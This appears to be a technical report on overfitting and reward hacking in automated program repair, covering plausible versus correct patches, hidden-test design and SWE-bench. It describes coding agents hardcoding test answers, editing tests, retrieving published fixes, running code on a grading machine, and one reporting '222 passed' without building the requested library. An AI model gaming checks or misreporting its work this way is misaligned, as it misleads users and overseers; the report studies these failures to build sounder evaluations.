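# Reward hacking of fixed test suites by automated program repair, and the design of holdout evaluations

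## Test-based program repair and what a passing test suite shows

Automated program repair software searches for a patch, a change to a faulty program's code, that makes the program pass a given set of tests. A test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. Programmers write such tests anyway, and a computer can usually run them in seconds or minutes, so they are a convenient but incomplete substitute for a full statement of what the program should do. A patch can pass every test and still leave the fault in place, or break something that no test covers.

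*Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of the field, traces test-based program repair to the mid-1990s, when Stumptner and Wotawa used a set of tests to repair programs written in a toy language. Large companies now use it on live code. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's repair system, FlowAgent, has attempted fixes on 781,874 code changes since October 2025.

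### The repair loop

A repair system takes in a faulty program and a test suite. At least one test must fail, to expose the fault. The tests that already pass check that the repair does not break existing behaviour. This approach assumes, as Xuan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) state in *Nopol*, that the suite models the program thoroughly.

A simple example is a faulty function that should report whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, leap years are those divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The function returns true for every year divisible by 4. Its visible tests (tests whose content or results the repair system can use while it searches) cover four years. The test on 1900 fails because the function returns true when the correct answer is false. The tests on 2000 (true), 2023 (false) and 2024 (true) pass.

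The system begins by looking for a likely place to edit. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022), in a survey of the field, describe a scoring rule, Tarantula, that compares how often failing and passing tests run each statement *s*:

score(*s*) = (fail(*s*) / allfail) ÷ (pass(*s*) / allpass + fail(*s*) / allfail)

Here fail(*s*) and pass(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run statement *s*, and allfail and allpass are the totals for the whole suite. A statement that only failing tests run scores 1, and one that every test runs scores 0.5. The leap-year function has a single line, so the system can only choose that one. The system then proposes a patch, applies it and runs the tests. It stops when a patch passes them all or when it has used up its search budget (the time, number of candidates or number of refinement steps its operator allows).

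Suppose the loop produces the condition "divisible by 4 and not equal to 1900". All four visible tests pass and the search ends, but the function still wrongly classifies 2100 as a leap year.

| Rule in the function | 1900 | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | 2100 (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required answer | false | true | false | true | false |
| Original: divisible by 4 | **true** | true | false | true | **true** |
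| Divisible by 4 and not equal to 1900 | false | true | false | true | **true** |
| Divisible by 4 and not by 100 | false | **false** | false | true | false |
| Divisible by 4, and either not by 100 or also by 400 | false | true | false | true | false |

*Wrong answers in bold.*

The condition in the fourth row, "divisible by 4 and not by 100", is a natural mistake, and only the visible test on 2000 rules it out. Without that test, the loop could have accepted this patch. The patch would also have passed the hidden test on 2100, because a hidden test catches only mistakes that affect the result for its own input.

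In their survey, Gao and colleagues give a similar example, a function that should check whether a string contains a given character but stops one position short. Three tests search for "?" or "!", so a patch that always returns true for those two characters passes all three. They recommend the smallest possible edit instead, arguing that small edits are less likely to cater to special cases. But the edit they print moves the loop's limit too far, so the function reads one position past the last character. This may be a slip, but none of the three tests would reveal it.

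### Three families of repair system

Systems differ mainly in how they generate the next candidate. GenProg, the best-known of the early tools, uses genetic search. It deletes, inserts and replaces statements at random, keeps the variants that pass more tests, and recombines them. It copies the code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, so it is unlikely to produce the exception for 1900 unless the program already contains something similar. RSRepair uses random search, makes only one edit per candidate, and abandons a candidate at the first failed test.

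Constraint-based systems work backwards from the tests. They replace the suspect expression with an unknown function *f* and work out what values *f* must return for each test to pass. For the leap-year function the constraint is

¬*f*(1900) ∧ *f*(2000) ∧ ¬*f*(2023) ∧ *f*(2024)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A solver then looks for an expression, made of the variables, constants and operators on offer, that satisfies it. Nopol, which repairs conditions in Java programs, belongs here. The correct rule satisfies the constraint and so does the exception for 1900, and nothing in the formula favours the one over the other.

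The current family of repair tools consists of language-model agents. *RepairAgent* (2024) described its system as the first autonomous agent for program repair. Such an agent inspects the code, proposes a patch, runs tests, reads the output and revises. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 public records of these agents at work and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, with averages for particular agents and models ranging from 2 to 19. The stopping rule still applies to these agents. FlowAgent gets at most 100 tool calls and 30 minutes. Its creators chose the time limit because the median Google developer returns to a failing change after about 27 minutes.

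### Plausible patches and correct patches

The vocabulary for judging patches comes largely from *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015). A plausible patch passes every test the repair system used to judge candidates during its search. A correct patch makes the program do what its users require on all inputs, tested or not. A patch that is plausible but not correct is a false fix.

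The distinction between plausible and correct patches changed how researchers judged the early tools. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues examined the patches and found plausible ones for 18 defects and correct ones for 2.

Errors in the scripts that ran the tests, not weak coverage, caused the drop from 55 to 18. The scripts had let through patches that gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs. This report therefore uses "evaluator" to mean everything that turns a patch into a verdict: tests, expected outputs, scripts, machine settings and time limits. A frozen evaluator is one that its operators finalize before the search starts and that the repair system cannot change.

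Correctness is harder to define than plausibility. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines a correct patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". *ComPass* (2026) requires a patch to behave the same as the developers' intended fix. Many evaluators use the reference fix, the developers' own repair of the same fault, to build or check tests. The reference fix is a good guide to what the program should do, but a correct patch can use different code. The leap-year rule, for example, can be written in several equally good ways. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developers' patches. Some of the 45 changed a different part of the program.

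Newer tools still produce false fixes. FlowAgent confirms that the tests pass before it offers a fix, but three experienced developers who assessed its work on 195 randomly selected test failures judged the fix correct in 131 cases, about two thirds.

### Hidden tests and the SWE-bench arrangement

Hidden tests, or held-out tests, are tests that the operator keeps from the repair system until it has chosen its final patch. The operator must also hide the results. If a system learns that its patch failed a test and then tries another patch, the test has helped to select the patch, so Wu and colleagues count it as part of the search. The idea of holding out tests comes from machine learning, where researchers train a model on one set of data and assess it on another. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) applied it to program repair in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*

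Most coding agents are now evaluated on hidden tests through SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public GitHub history of 12 Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

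The agent receives the issue text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs the developers' tests, which include the fail-to-pass tests and a median of 51 others that check existing behaviour. The task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. Successors use the same scheme with a different set of tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified, a subset with more reliable tasks, and versions for other programming languages and longer tasks.

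Here the agent has no failing test to start from, unlike in the leap-year loop. If the leap-year bug were presented this way, the agent would get a complaint that the function treats 1900 as a leap year, and it would have to write its own test. Real issues also arrive without a failing test. The fail-to-pass tests stay hidden, but many of the tests of existing behaviour are already in the repository. The agent can run these, though it does not know which ones the benchmark will use.

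A fail-to-pass test shows that it can tell the faulty program from the developers' repaired one, which is less than it may seem. The test on 1900 does that, and the exception for 1900 passes it. In 40 per cent of SWE-bench tasks there are at least two fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60 per cent a single test carries the whole check on the reported problem. (Later audits found other flaws in these tests as well.)

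With hidden tests in hand, an evaluator can compute an overfitting rate:

overfitting rate = plausible patches that fail the hidden tests ÷ all plausible patches

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured test overfitting on 449 tasks in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. A language model wrote the patches, and a test generator using the same model wrote visible tests from the issue text. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33 per cent) failed. Both models are long out of date, and the choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of model, since 50 failures out of all 449 tasks would be 11 per cent.

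Lin and colleagues studied the SWE-bench tasks that two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, failed. Depending on the setting, 81 to 100 per cent of the patches for these tasks had passed the checks that the agent itself chose to run. An agent's report that its tests pass therefore does little to distinguish its failed patches from its successful ones.

A related measure, the visible-hidden gap, is a single program's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the hidden tests. If the hidden tests cover 2100 and 2400, the patch with the exception for 1900 passes all the visible tests and half of the hidden ones, so its gap is 0.5.

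Neither measure counts false fixes exactly. Hidden tests are a finite sample too, so some false fixes pass them. Hidden tests can also cause false rejections, where a correct patch fails because a test requires something that the task did not, such as the exact wording of an error message.

### Overfitting, exploitation and contamination

A high score on a repair benchmark can mislead in three ways, which call for different remedies. Overfitting means that the patch fits the visible tests but does not generalise. This can happen without any misbehaviour, since a constraint solver that adds a special case for 1900 has done exactly what its operator asked. Exploitation means getting the score without doing the task. An agent might edit the test file so that the test for 1900 expects true, or make the function look up its answers in that file. Contamination means that the answer was in the model's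 training data. A contaminated model may produce a correct leap-year function, but its score will still overstate how well it repairs faults that are new to it.

Hidden tests are good at exposing the exception for 1900. They also catch a function that reads its answers from the visible test file, since the hidden inputs are not in it. They do not detect contamination, because a memorised reference fix passes them. SWE-bench's tests are hidden during the search, but the projects are public, and both the fix and its tests may have been in the training data. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. But the models of that year resolved under 5 per cent of tasks in either period, so there was little room for a difference. Wu and colleagues insist on separate evidence for contamination and overfitting, because a task's tests can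 be weak or strong whether it is new or has already leaked.

### Two usages of "reward hacking"

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by maximising a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain that reward, and distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the environment is too loosely constrained. In program repair, weak tests are a flawed reward, and writing better tests addresses the problem. If the agent can edit the test file, the environment is too loosely constrained, and locking the file addresses that.

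Some researchers apply the term "reward hacking" to any gap between score and goal. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) set agents to build whole programs from a specification and define the "reward hacking gap" as Δ = *s*<sub>val</sub> − *s*<sub>test</sub>, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. They treat any positive Δ as gaming, arguing that their held-out tests only combine features that the specification already requires. A positive Δ is therefore evidence that the program is deficient, but not that the agent gamed the tests, since an honest programmer who missed an interaction between two features would produce the same gap.

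Others reserve the term "reward hacking" for deliberate exploits. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) count hardcoded test answers and tampering with the test procedure, but not honest attempts that miss an edge case. They treat heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem, as a separate class of misaligned behaviour. Because they can't observe intention directly, they classify solutions mostly by the form of the code.

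If the leap-year function's test on 2000 is hidden instead of visible, a system that submits "divisible by 4 and not by 100" has a positive gap. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, but an ordinary mistake in the narrow sense. Conversely, Gabor and colleagues saw an agent hardcode a few test answers and still fail the visible tests, an exploit that may leave no gap.

Published rates of reward hacking can differ tenfold depending only on whether heuristic solutions are counted along with hardcoded answers. On 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded test answers in 2.1 per cent of cases and wrote heuristic solutions in another 20.7 per cent.

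## How a patch passes its tests without fixing the fault

A passing test suite can mislead in at least eight ways. The patch may delete the feature that fails, special-case the tested inputs, fix only one case of a general fault, fix the fault but break something untested, or consist of parts that pass separately but do not work together. The repair system may also change the tests, interfere with the scoring script, or copy a published answer. A copied answer is often correct, so it is not strictly a false fix, but it still inflates the score. Hidden tests catch some of these problems well but cannot catch others.

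An automated search can easily find a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) counted the patches in the search spaces of two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, for 69 defects in eight open-source programs. For 45 of the defects there was no correct patch, and no defect had more than four. Incorrect patches that passed every test were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones. For the PHP interpreter, the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had about ten times as many tests as any other in the set. Wu and colleagues treat the ratios as specific to these older tools, and a language model does propose sensible code more often than a blind search, but weak tests rule out few wrong patches however they are generated.

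### Deleting the functionality that fails

Suppose a program contains a safety check that sometimes fires when it should not. The test suite has one test where the check fires wrongly and none where it should fire. Deleting the check makes every test pass.

Qi and colleagues found that the best-known early tools mostly produced patches that passed their tests without fixing the fault. They collected the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a relative of GenProg that searches in a fixed order instead of at random. They applied each patch, recompiled the program and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Then they read every plausible patch in context to judge whether it was correct, and for each incorrect one they produced a test that exposes the error.

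| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |

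Across the three tools, 163 of 181 plausible patches (90 per cent) only removed functionality. This count includes patches that insert a return or exit statement, which stops the program from reaching the code below it. Many of the patches looked more complicated, so a reader skimming the changed lines could easily have missed that they only removed functionality. The benchmark was also flawed, because 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to program behaviour rather than bugs.

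Some of the deletions were dangerous. In libtiff, an image library, the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow and so reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Others removed the code that frees memory, which stops a crash at the price of a memory leak. (Human developers sometimes do this as well, as Qi and colleagues point out.)

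Kali is a repair tool that can only delete functionality, built to test how much of the reported success deletion alone could explain. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or removes a statement. It tries these changes on the 500 most suspicious statements, which gave fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each defect it patched. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, as many as AE and more than GenProg. In two of the three correct cases, the developers had also fixed the defect by deleting an "if" statement, so removing code is occasionally the right repair.

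A tool like Kali, which only removes functionality, makes a good control. If its patch passes a task's visible tests and removal is not the right repair, those tests cannot distinguish a correct repair from a removal.

Stronger tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues reran it on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and new tests that exposed each false fix. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests to expose those patches, it found none. One possible reason is that GenProg could not generate the correct patches. Another is that most of these programs failed only one test to begin with, so the number of tests passed could not show whether the search was getting closer to a fix.

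Deleting a feature is the easiest kind of false fix to expose, because any hidden test that uses the feature normally will fail.

### Special-casing the tested inputs

Some patches handle the tested cases individually instead of implementing the general rule, such as a leap-year function that makes an exception for 1900. The code usually contains a value copied from a test: a literal input, an expected string, a file name, or a table that maps inputs to answers. An agent may write such code after failing to find the general rule. An extreme example is a C compiler from SpecBench that worked by memorising its tests.

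*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can arrive at the same code. The agent can open the test file and hard-code the expected outputs, or it can special-case a worked example from the problem statement without opening a file. Hiding the test file therefore does not fully prevent special-casing. The study does not count reading the tests alone as reward hacking, which seems right, since programmers read tests to learn what the code should do.

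Hidden tests catch special-casing well as long as their inputs are new. A hidden test that repeats 1900 under another name adds nothing.

### Fixing one case, or breaking another

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the most useful definitions of the next two kinds. It divides all possible inputs to the faulty program into *I*<sub>bug</sub>, where the program behaves incorrectly, and *I*<sub>correct</sub>, where it behaves correctly. A correct patch fixes the behaviour for every input in *I*<sub>bug</sub> without changing it for any in *I*<sub>correct</sub>. "Incomplete fixing" leaves the behaviour wrong for some inputs in *I*<sub>bug</sub>, while "regression introduction" breaks it for some in *I*<sub>correct</sub>. A single patch can do both.

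For the leap-year function, *I*<sub>bug</sub> is the set of century years not divisible by 400, such as 1900, 2100 and 2200. The exception for 1900 corrects the output for only one of these years, so it is an incomplete fix. The rule "divisible by 4 and not by 100" corrects the output for all of them but breaks 2000 and 2400, which the original function handled correctly.

Special-casing is an extreme form of incomplete fixing. Milder forms look like ordinary code. A patch might add a missing check to the function named in the bug report but leave the same omission in two others. It might also treat only the symptom. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which scores agents on repair tasks, counts it as an exploit when an agent deliberately substitutes a temporary recovery for a durable fix. A regression is often invisible in the changed lines because the code it breaks is somewhere else.

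Incomplete fixes and regressions need different tests. Yu and colleagues tried to improve the repair tool Nopol with automatically generated tests, on 224 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. A test generator has no specification of what the program should do, so it runs the existing program and records the outputs as the expected ones. These outputs are right for inputs in *I*<sub>correct</sub>, where they guard against regressions, but wrong for inputs in *I*<sub>bug</sub>. The method discards any generated test that contradicts the handwritten ones, which removes some of the wrong outputs. It reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs whose patches had caused them, but did very little for incomplete fixes.

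For the leap-year function, for example, a generator that runs the faulty code on 2100 will record the wrong answer, "true", as the expected output. A function with an exception only for 1900 passes both this test and the visible test on 1900, so the generated test could survive the filter and count against the correct patch. Hidden tests for incomplete fixes therefore need expected outputs from a source other than the faulty program.

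The reference fix is the obvious source of additional tests. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' own fixes for Defects4J and ran them on 638 patches from 14 repair systems. Human analysts had labelled 381 of the patches as false fixes. The tests detected 274 of these (72 per cent), plus 10 false fixes that the analysts had labelled correct.

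Some of the 107 patches that escaped may not be false fixes, because the human labels are unreliable too. Three repair tools produced the same patch for one bug in a charting library. One research team called it correct, another called it a false fix and a third could not decide. A panel of outside experts then judged it a false fix. After a long email exchange with Ye and colleagues, two of the teams agreed that it was correct. Still, a large hidden suite built from the reference fix can evidently miss a good share of false fixes, so treating every patch that passes such a suite as correct will overstate the number of correct patches.

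### Parts that do not work together

Larger patches can fail where their parts interact. For example, an agent might write two functions for a calendar program, one that returns months numbered from 0 to 11 and another that expects them numbered from 1 to 12. Each passes its own tests, but together they give the wrong month. Hidden tests catch this only if they use the parts together, as the held-out tests in SpecBench do.

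A related failure occurs when the part that passes is not the part the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, in a different web framework. The agents were building software rather than repairing it, but the scoring works the same way. The instructions required a reusable library, a set of components that other programs can import. The original table served as the specification, so the agents could look up any detail of the required behaviour.

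The evaluation used 222 automated browser tests, which click, drag and type as a user would. Because a library has no page of its own to test, the tests ran on a small demonstration application built to use the library.

Ma and colleagues ran two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5, three times under each of three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them as often as it liked but saw only their names and whether they passed. Only one of these two arrangements included an instruction warning the agent to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".

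After each run, Ma and colleagues checked whether the demonstration used the library or its own copy of the code for each of four table functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demonstration bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
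| Could run them, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries. With them, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests, but in 7 of those 11 the demonstration bypassed the library for at least one function. In the remaining run, which passed 161, the agent never used the tests and wrote a genuine library. Of the 20 functions bypassed across the seven runs, the library had working code for 12 and none for the other 8. One agent reported "222 passed" and finished components for sorting, selection and resizing, but it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library.

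Ma and colleagues found the most convincing evidence by replacing a library method with an empty one and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so they did not depend on the library's resizing code. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run that did use its library. None of the 12 ignored pieces of library code affected the test results.

The experiment covered one task in 18 runs, so it cannot show how common the failure is. The scores in the first arrangement are also less certain than the others. Those agents had built no demonstration the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote one by hand for each library, and correcting a mistake in one demonstration lowered that library's score from 170 to 148. All three Claude runs with the warning produced a working library that passed every test, so access to the tests did not always do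 harm. Ma and colleagues do not call the behaviour cheating, because the tests were accurate and a proper library would have passed them all.

More hidden tests of the same kind would not have helped much, because they would have run on the same demonstration, which did sort and resize. A test that imports the library into a fresh application would have exposed the problem. Hidden tests should therefore use the program the way its users will.

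### Changing the tests or the scoring

An agent that can edit the tests can weaken a check, replace an expected output, or mark a test to be skipped. An agent that can modify the rest of the evaluator can change which tests run, their time limits, or what the scoring script counts as a pass. In both cases, the patch may pass without improving the program.

Some test edits are legitimate, because a repair that changes what the program should do can require updates to the old tests. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, does not count test updates as tampering if they express the behaviour of the correct fix. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* counts every edit to the test file as tampering, whatever its effect, because the rules given to its agents in some conditions prohibited editing the file. Two studies could therefore report different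 rates of tampering for the same agent. *FrogNano* also notes that a patch that changes only test files usually gains nothing. This is expected wherever the benchmark runs its own copies of the tests.

A patch can interfere with its own scoring by accident. Qi and colleagues found an example in GenProg's evaluator. The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it on the patched PHP interpreter, so a patch could affect its own test results. The evaluator checked only part of the script's exit code, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a success. Of 167 accepted PHP patches, 138 gave a wrong output on at least one test.

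In libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. This let through 137 incorrect patches out of 155. Qi and colleagues call such a check a "weak proxy". Together, PHP and libtiff account for 275 of the 304 GenProg patches that failed their own tests. GenProg changed statements at random, without modelling the scoring script, but a search that keeps whatever scores well will keep patches that exploit a scoring error.

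Current agents can deliberately find such weaknesses. In an early version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

Hidden tests do not help if the compromised evaluator also runs them. The remedy is to take only the patch from the agent's environment and run it under a frozen evaluator. Recording which tests ran and the result of each, as Wu and colleagues recommend, also helps, because a skipped test can otherwise look like a passing one.

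### Copying a published answer

The reference fix for a public project is usually on the internet. An agent with network access may find it there, and an agent with the project's full version history may find it offline. A copied reference fix passes every hidden test, as a memorised one does. That may be fine for someone who only wants the bug fixed, but it is no evidence that the agent can repair a new fault.

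The best figures on how often this happens come from *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026). The team trains coding models on repair tasks built from GitHub pull requests. An automated review checked the attempts of one model, Qwen-Turbo, at these tasks for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Qwen-Turbo passed the tests in 60.0 per cent of all attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Attempts with this behaviour that passed (%) |
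|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Deciding on a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Altering the test configuration or environment | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7 | 47.3 |

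Only the two kinds of outside lookup were associated with an above-average pass rate. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and switched off network access for tasks that did not need it, and believes this removed most of the advantage of the other behaviours. That is plausible, but agents may also use these behaviours mainly on hard tasks they are already failing, which would produce the same pattern. The correlations are weak in any case.

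The percentages count suspicious behaviour, not proven cheating, as the team's own examples show. The example of retrieving a fix is clear, since the agent identified the pull request that had solved its task and requested the code. In the example of changing tests, though, the agent left the existing tests alone and added a new test file to reproduce a bug in Django, a web framework. In the example of altering the configuration, the agent planned to skip a test on software versions where the feature does not work, which a maintainer might also do. In Carbon, a PHP library for dates, an agent added a special rule for the default settings because the visible tests expected one. This might be overfitting or how the library should behave, and a hidden test with other settings could help to settle which.

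Shortcuts became much more common when training rewarded them. The Qwen Team trained one version of the model with test results as the only reward, then evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified. It passed 36.5 per cent of attempts without a flagged shortcut and another 41.4 per cent with one, usually looking up the answer. Its ordinary score, which counts both, would have been 77.8 per cent. A second version, which lost reward whenever an automated monitor flagged a shortcut, passed 65.0 per cent without a flag and 0.7 per cent with one. Its ordinary score was about 12 points lower, even though it passed far more attempts without a flagged shortcut. The same monitor was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so the second version may partly have learned to avoid what the monitor flags.

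### Signs and checks

| Kind | Visible sign | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the functionality that fails | Missing statements, early returns, conditions that are always true or always false | Hidden tests that use the feature normally |
| Special-casing the tested inputs | Inputs, names or expected outputs from the tests appear in the code | Hidden tests with new inputs |
| Fixing one case of a general fault | A narrow condition, or a change in only one of several places with the same fault | Hidden tests across the whole range of faulty inputs, with expected outputs from the reference fix or the specification |
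| Breaking untested behaviour | Often none; sometimes a change to code that other features share | The project's full test suite, plus tests that record what the original program did correctly |
| Parts that do not work together | Duplicate code, or components that nothing calls | Hidden tests that combine the parts and use them as a user would; emptying a component and running the tests again |
| Changing the tests or expected outputs | Edits to test files or stored outputs, new skip marks | Running the patch against untouched copies of the tests |
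| Interfering with the scoring script | Changes to test settings, or fewer test results than there are tests | Running the patch alone under a frozen evaluator, with a list of every test that ran |
| Copying a published answer | Lookups in the record of the agent's actions, or a patch that closely matches the published one | Reading that record; hidden tests cannot show it |

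## The basic experiment: repair with one suite, judge with another

Most of the evidence on how often repair systems overfit comes from variants of a single experiment:

1. Obtain two independent test suites for each faulty program.
2. Run the unrepaired program on both suites and record the results.
3. Give one suite to the repair system and let it search until it finds a plausible patch or uses up its search budget.
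4. Stop the search, then run the patched program on the other suite.
5. Compare that result with the unrepaired program's result on the same suite.

Two suites are independent if neither derives from the other. Splitting one suite at random gives weaker independence, because both halves miss whatever their author overlooked. The hidden tests must also run the code under repair. Smith and colleagues criticise an evaluation from around the same time for keeping only tests that never ran the faulty lines, since those tests miss the damage a patch is most likely to do.

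The last step is easy to skip, but without it a patched program that passes 90 per cent of the hidden tests can look good even if the unrepaired program passed 95 per cent.

### Two suites for 998 student programs

Few real projects have two thorough test suites, so Smith and colleagues used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and their earlier submissions supplied 998 different faulty programs.

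For each assignment, the instructor had written one suite from the requirements by dividing the possible inputs into classes and choosing one input from each. Smith and colleagues generated the second suite with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and computes inputs that reach its different branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand for any branch it missed. Each suite had 6 to 10 tests.

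In the main runs, the instructor's tests were visible and the generated ones hidden. Smith and colleagues used the 778 programs that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. For each program they made four visible suites, containing 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the instructor's tests, with the same ratio of passing to failing tests in each. The smallest suites had only two or three tests. They then ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) 20 times on each of the 3,112 combinations of program and suite, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool.

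GenProg found a plausible patch for 466 of the 778 programs and RSRepair for 444. GenProg's patches passed a median of 75.0 per cent of the hidden tests and a mean of 68.7 per cent. RSRepair's patches had the same median and a mean of 72.1 per cent. AE, which needs only one run per program, had a median of 50.0 per cent and a mean of 64.2 per cent.

These figures are pass rates for individual patches, not overfitting rates. The median patch has a visible-hidden gap of 0.25, which means two failures in a hidden suite of eight tests.

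The figures do not support a ranking of GenProg and RSRepair. In an earlier technical report on 956 of these programs, Smith and colleagues reported a mean of 83.5 per cent for GenProg and 65 per cent for RSRepair, so the order of the two tools reversed between versions. They found in both versions that the tools overfit.

### A patch that made the program worse

Smith and colleagues also swapped the suites, making the generated tests visible and the instructor's hidden. One of the programs they repaired this way was a student's attempt at the median assignment. It returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. It passed five of six visible tests and six of seven hidden ones.

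In one run, GenProg removed part of an earlier condition and added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. The patched program passed all six visible tests but only five of the hidden ones.

| Hidden test | Required answer | Student's program | After GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | **8** |
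| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | **none** | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | **2** |
| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

*Wrong answers in bold.*

The new rule is wrong, but none of the six visible tests can reveal it. Only one of them, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happens to be the median.

With the same tests and another seed, GenProg found a different patch, which returns the third number if no earlier condition applies. This patch is correct. Smith and colleagues consider it also flawed because it keeps the student's checks for equal numbers, but those checks are right, since if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. A single run of a randomised tool can therefore be misleading, even on a ten-line program.

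### Coverage, test authorship and starting quality

When GenProg and RSRepair built patches with more of the instructor's tests, the patches passed more of the hidden tests. Smith and colleagues describe this as an effect of coverage, but they varied the number of tests without measuring how much code the tests ran. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, though none of the relationships in the study was strong.

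Who wrote the visible tests mattered more. Patches built with the instructor's tests passed a much larger share of the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests passed of the instructor's. Smith and colleagues conclude that tests written from the requirements are a better guide for repair. One reason may be that the generated tests can sample the inputs poorly, as in the median assignment, where every generated test contains a zero and half of them repeat a number. But swapping the suites also changes which tests evaluate the patches, so some of the difference could arise because the instructor's tests are harder to pass.

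Programs that passed more visible tests before the repair also passed more hidden tests after it, but they had less wrong with them to start with, so the change in hidden-test results is more informative. With RSRepair, the better the original program, the worse the patch's effect on the hidden tests, and the patched version was often worse than the original. GenProg's patches tended to break more than they fixed in programs that passed under 75 per cent of the visible tests, and made little difference above that. Smith and colleagues also write that both tools help programs that fail many tests, but this does not fit their own trend line for GenProg.

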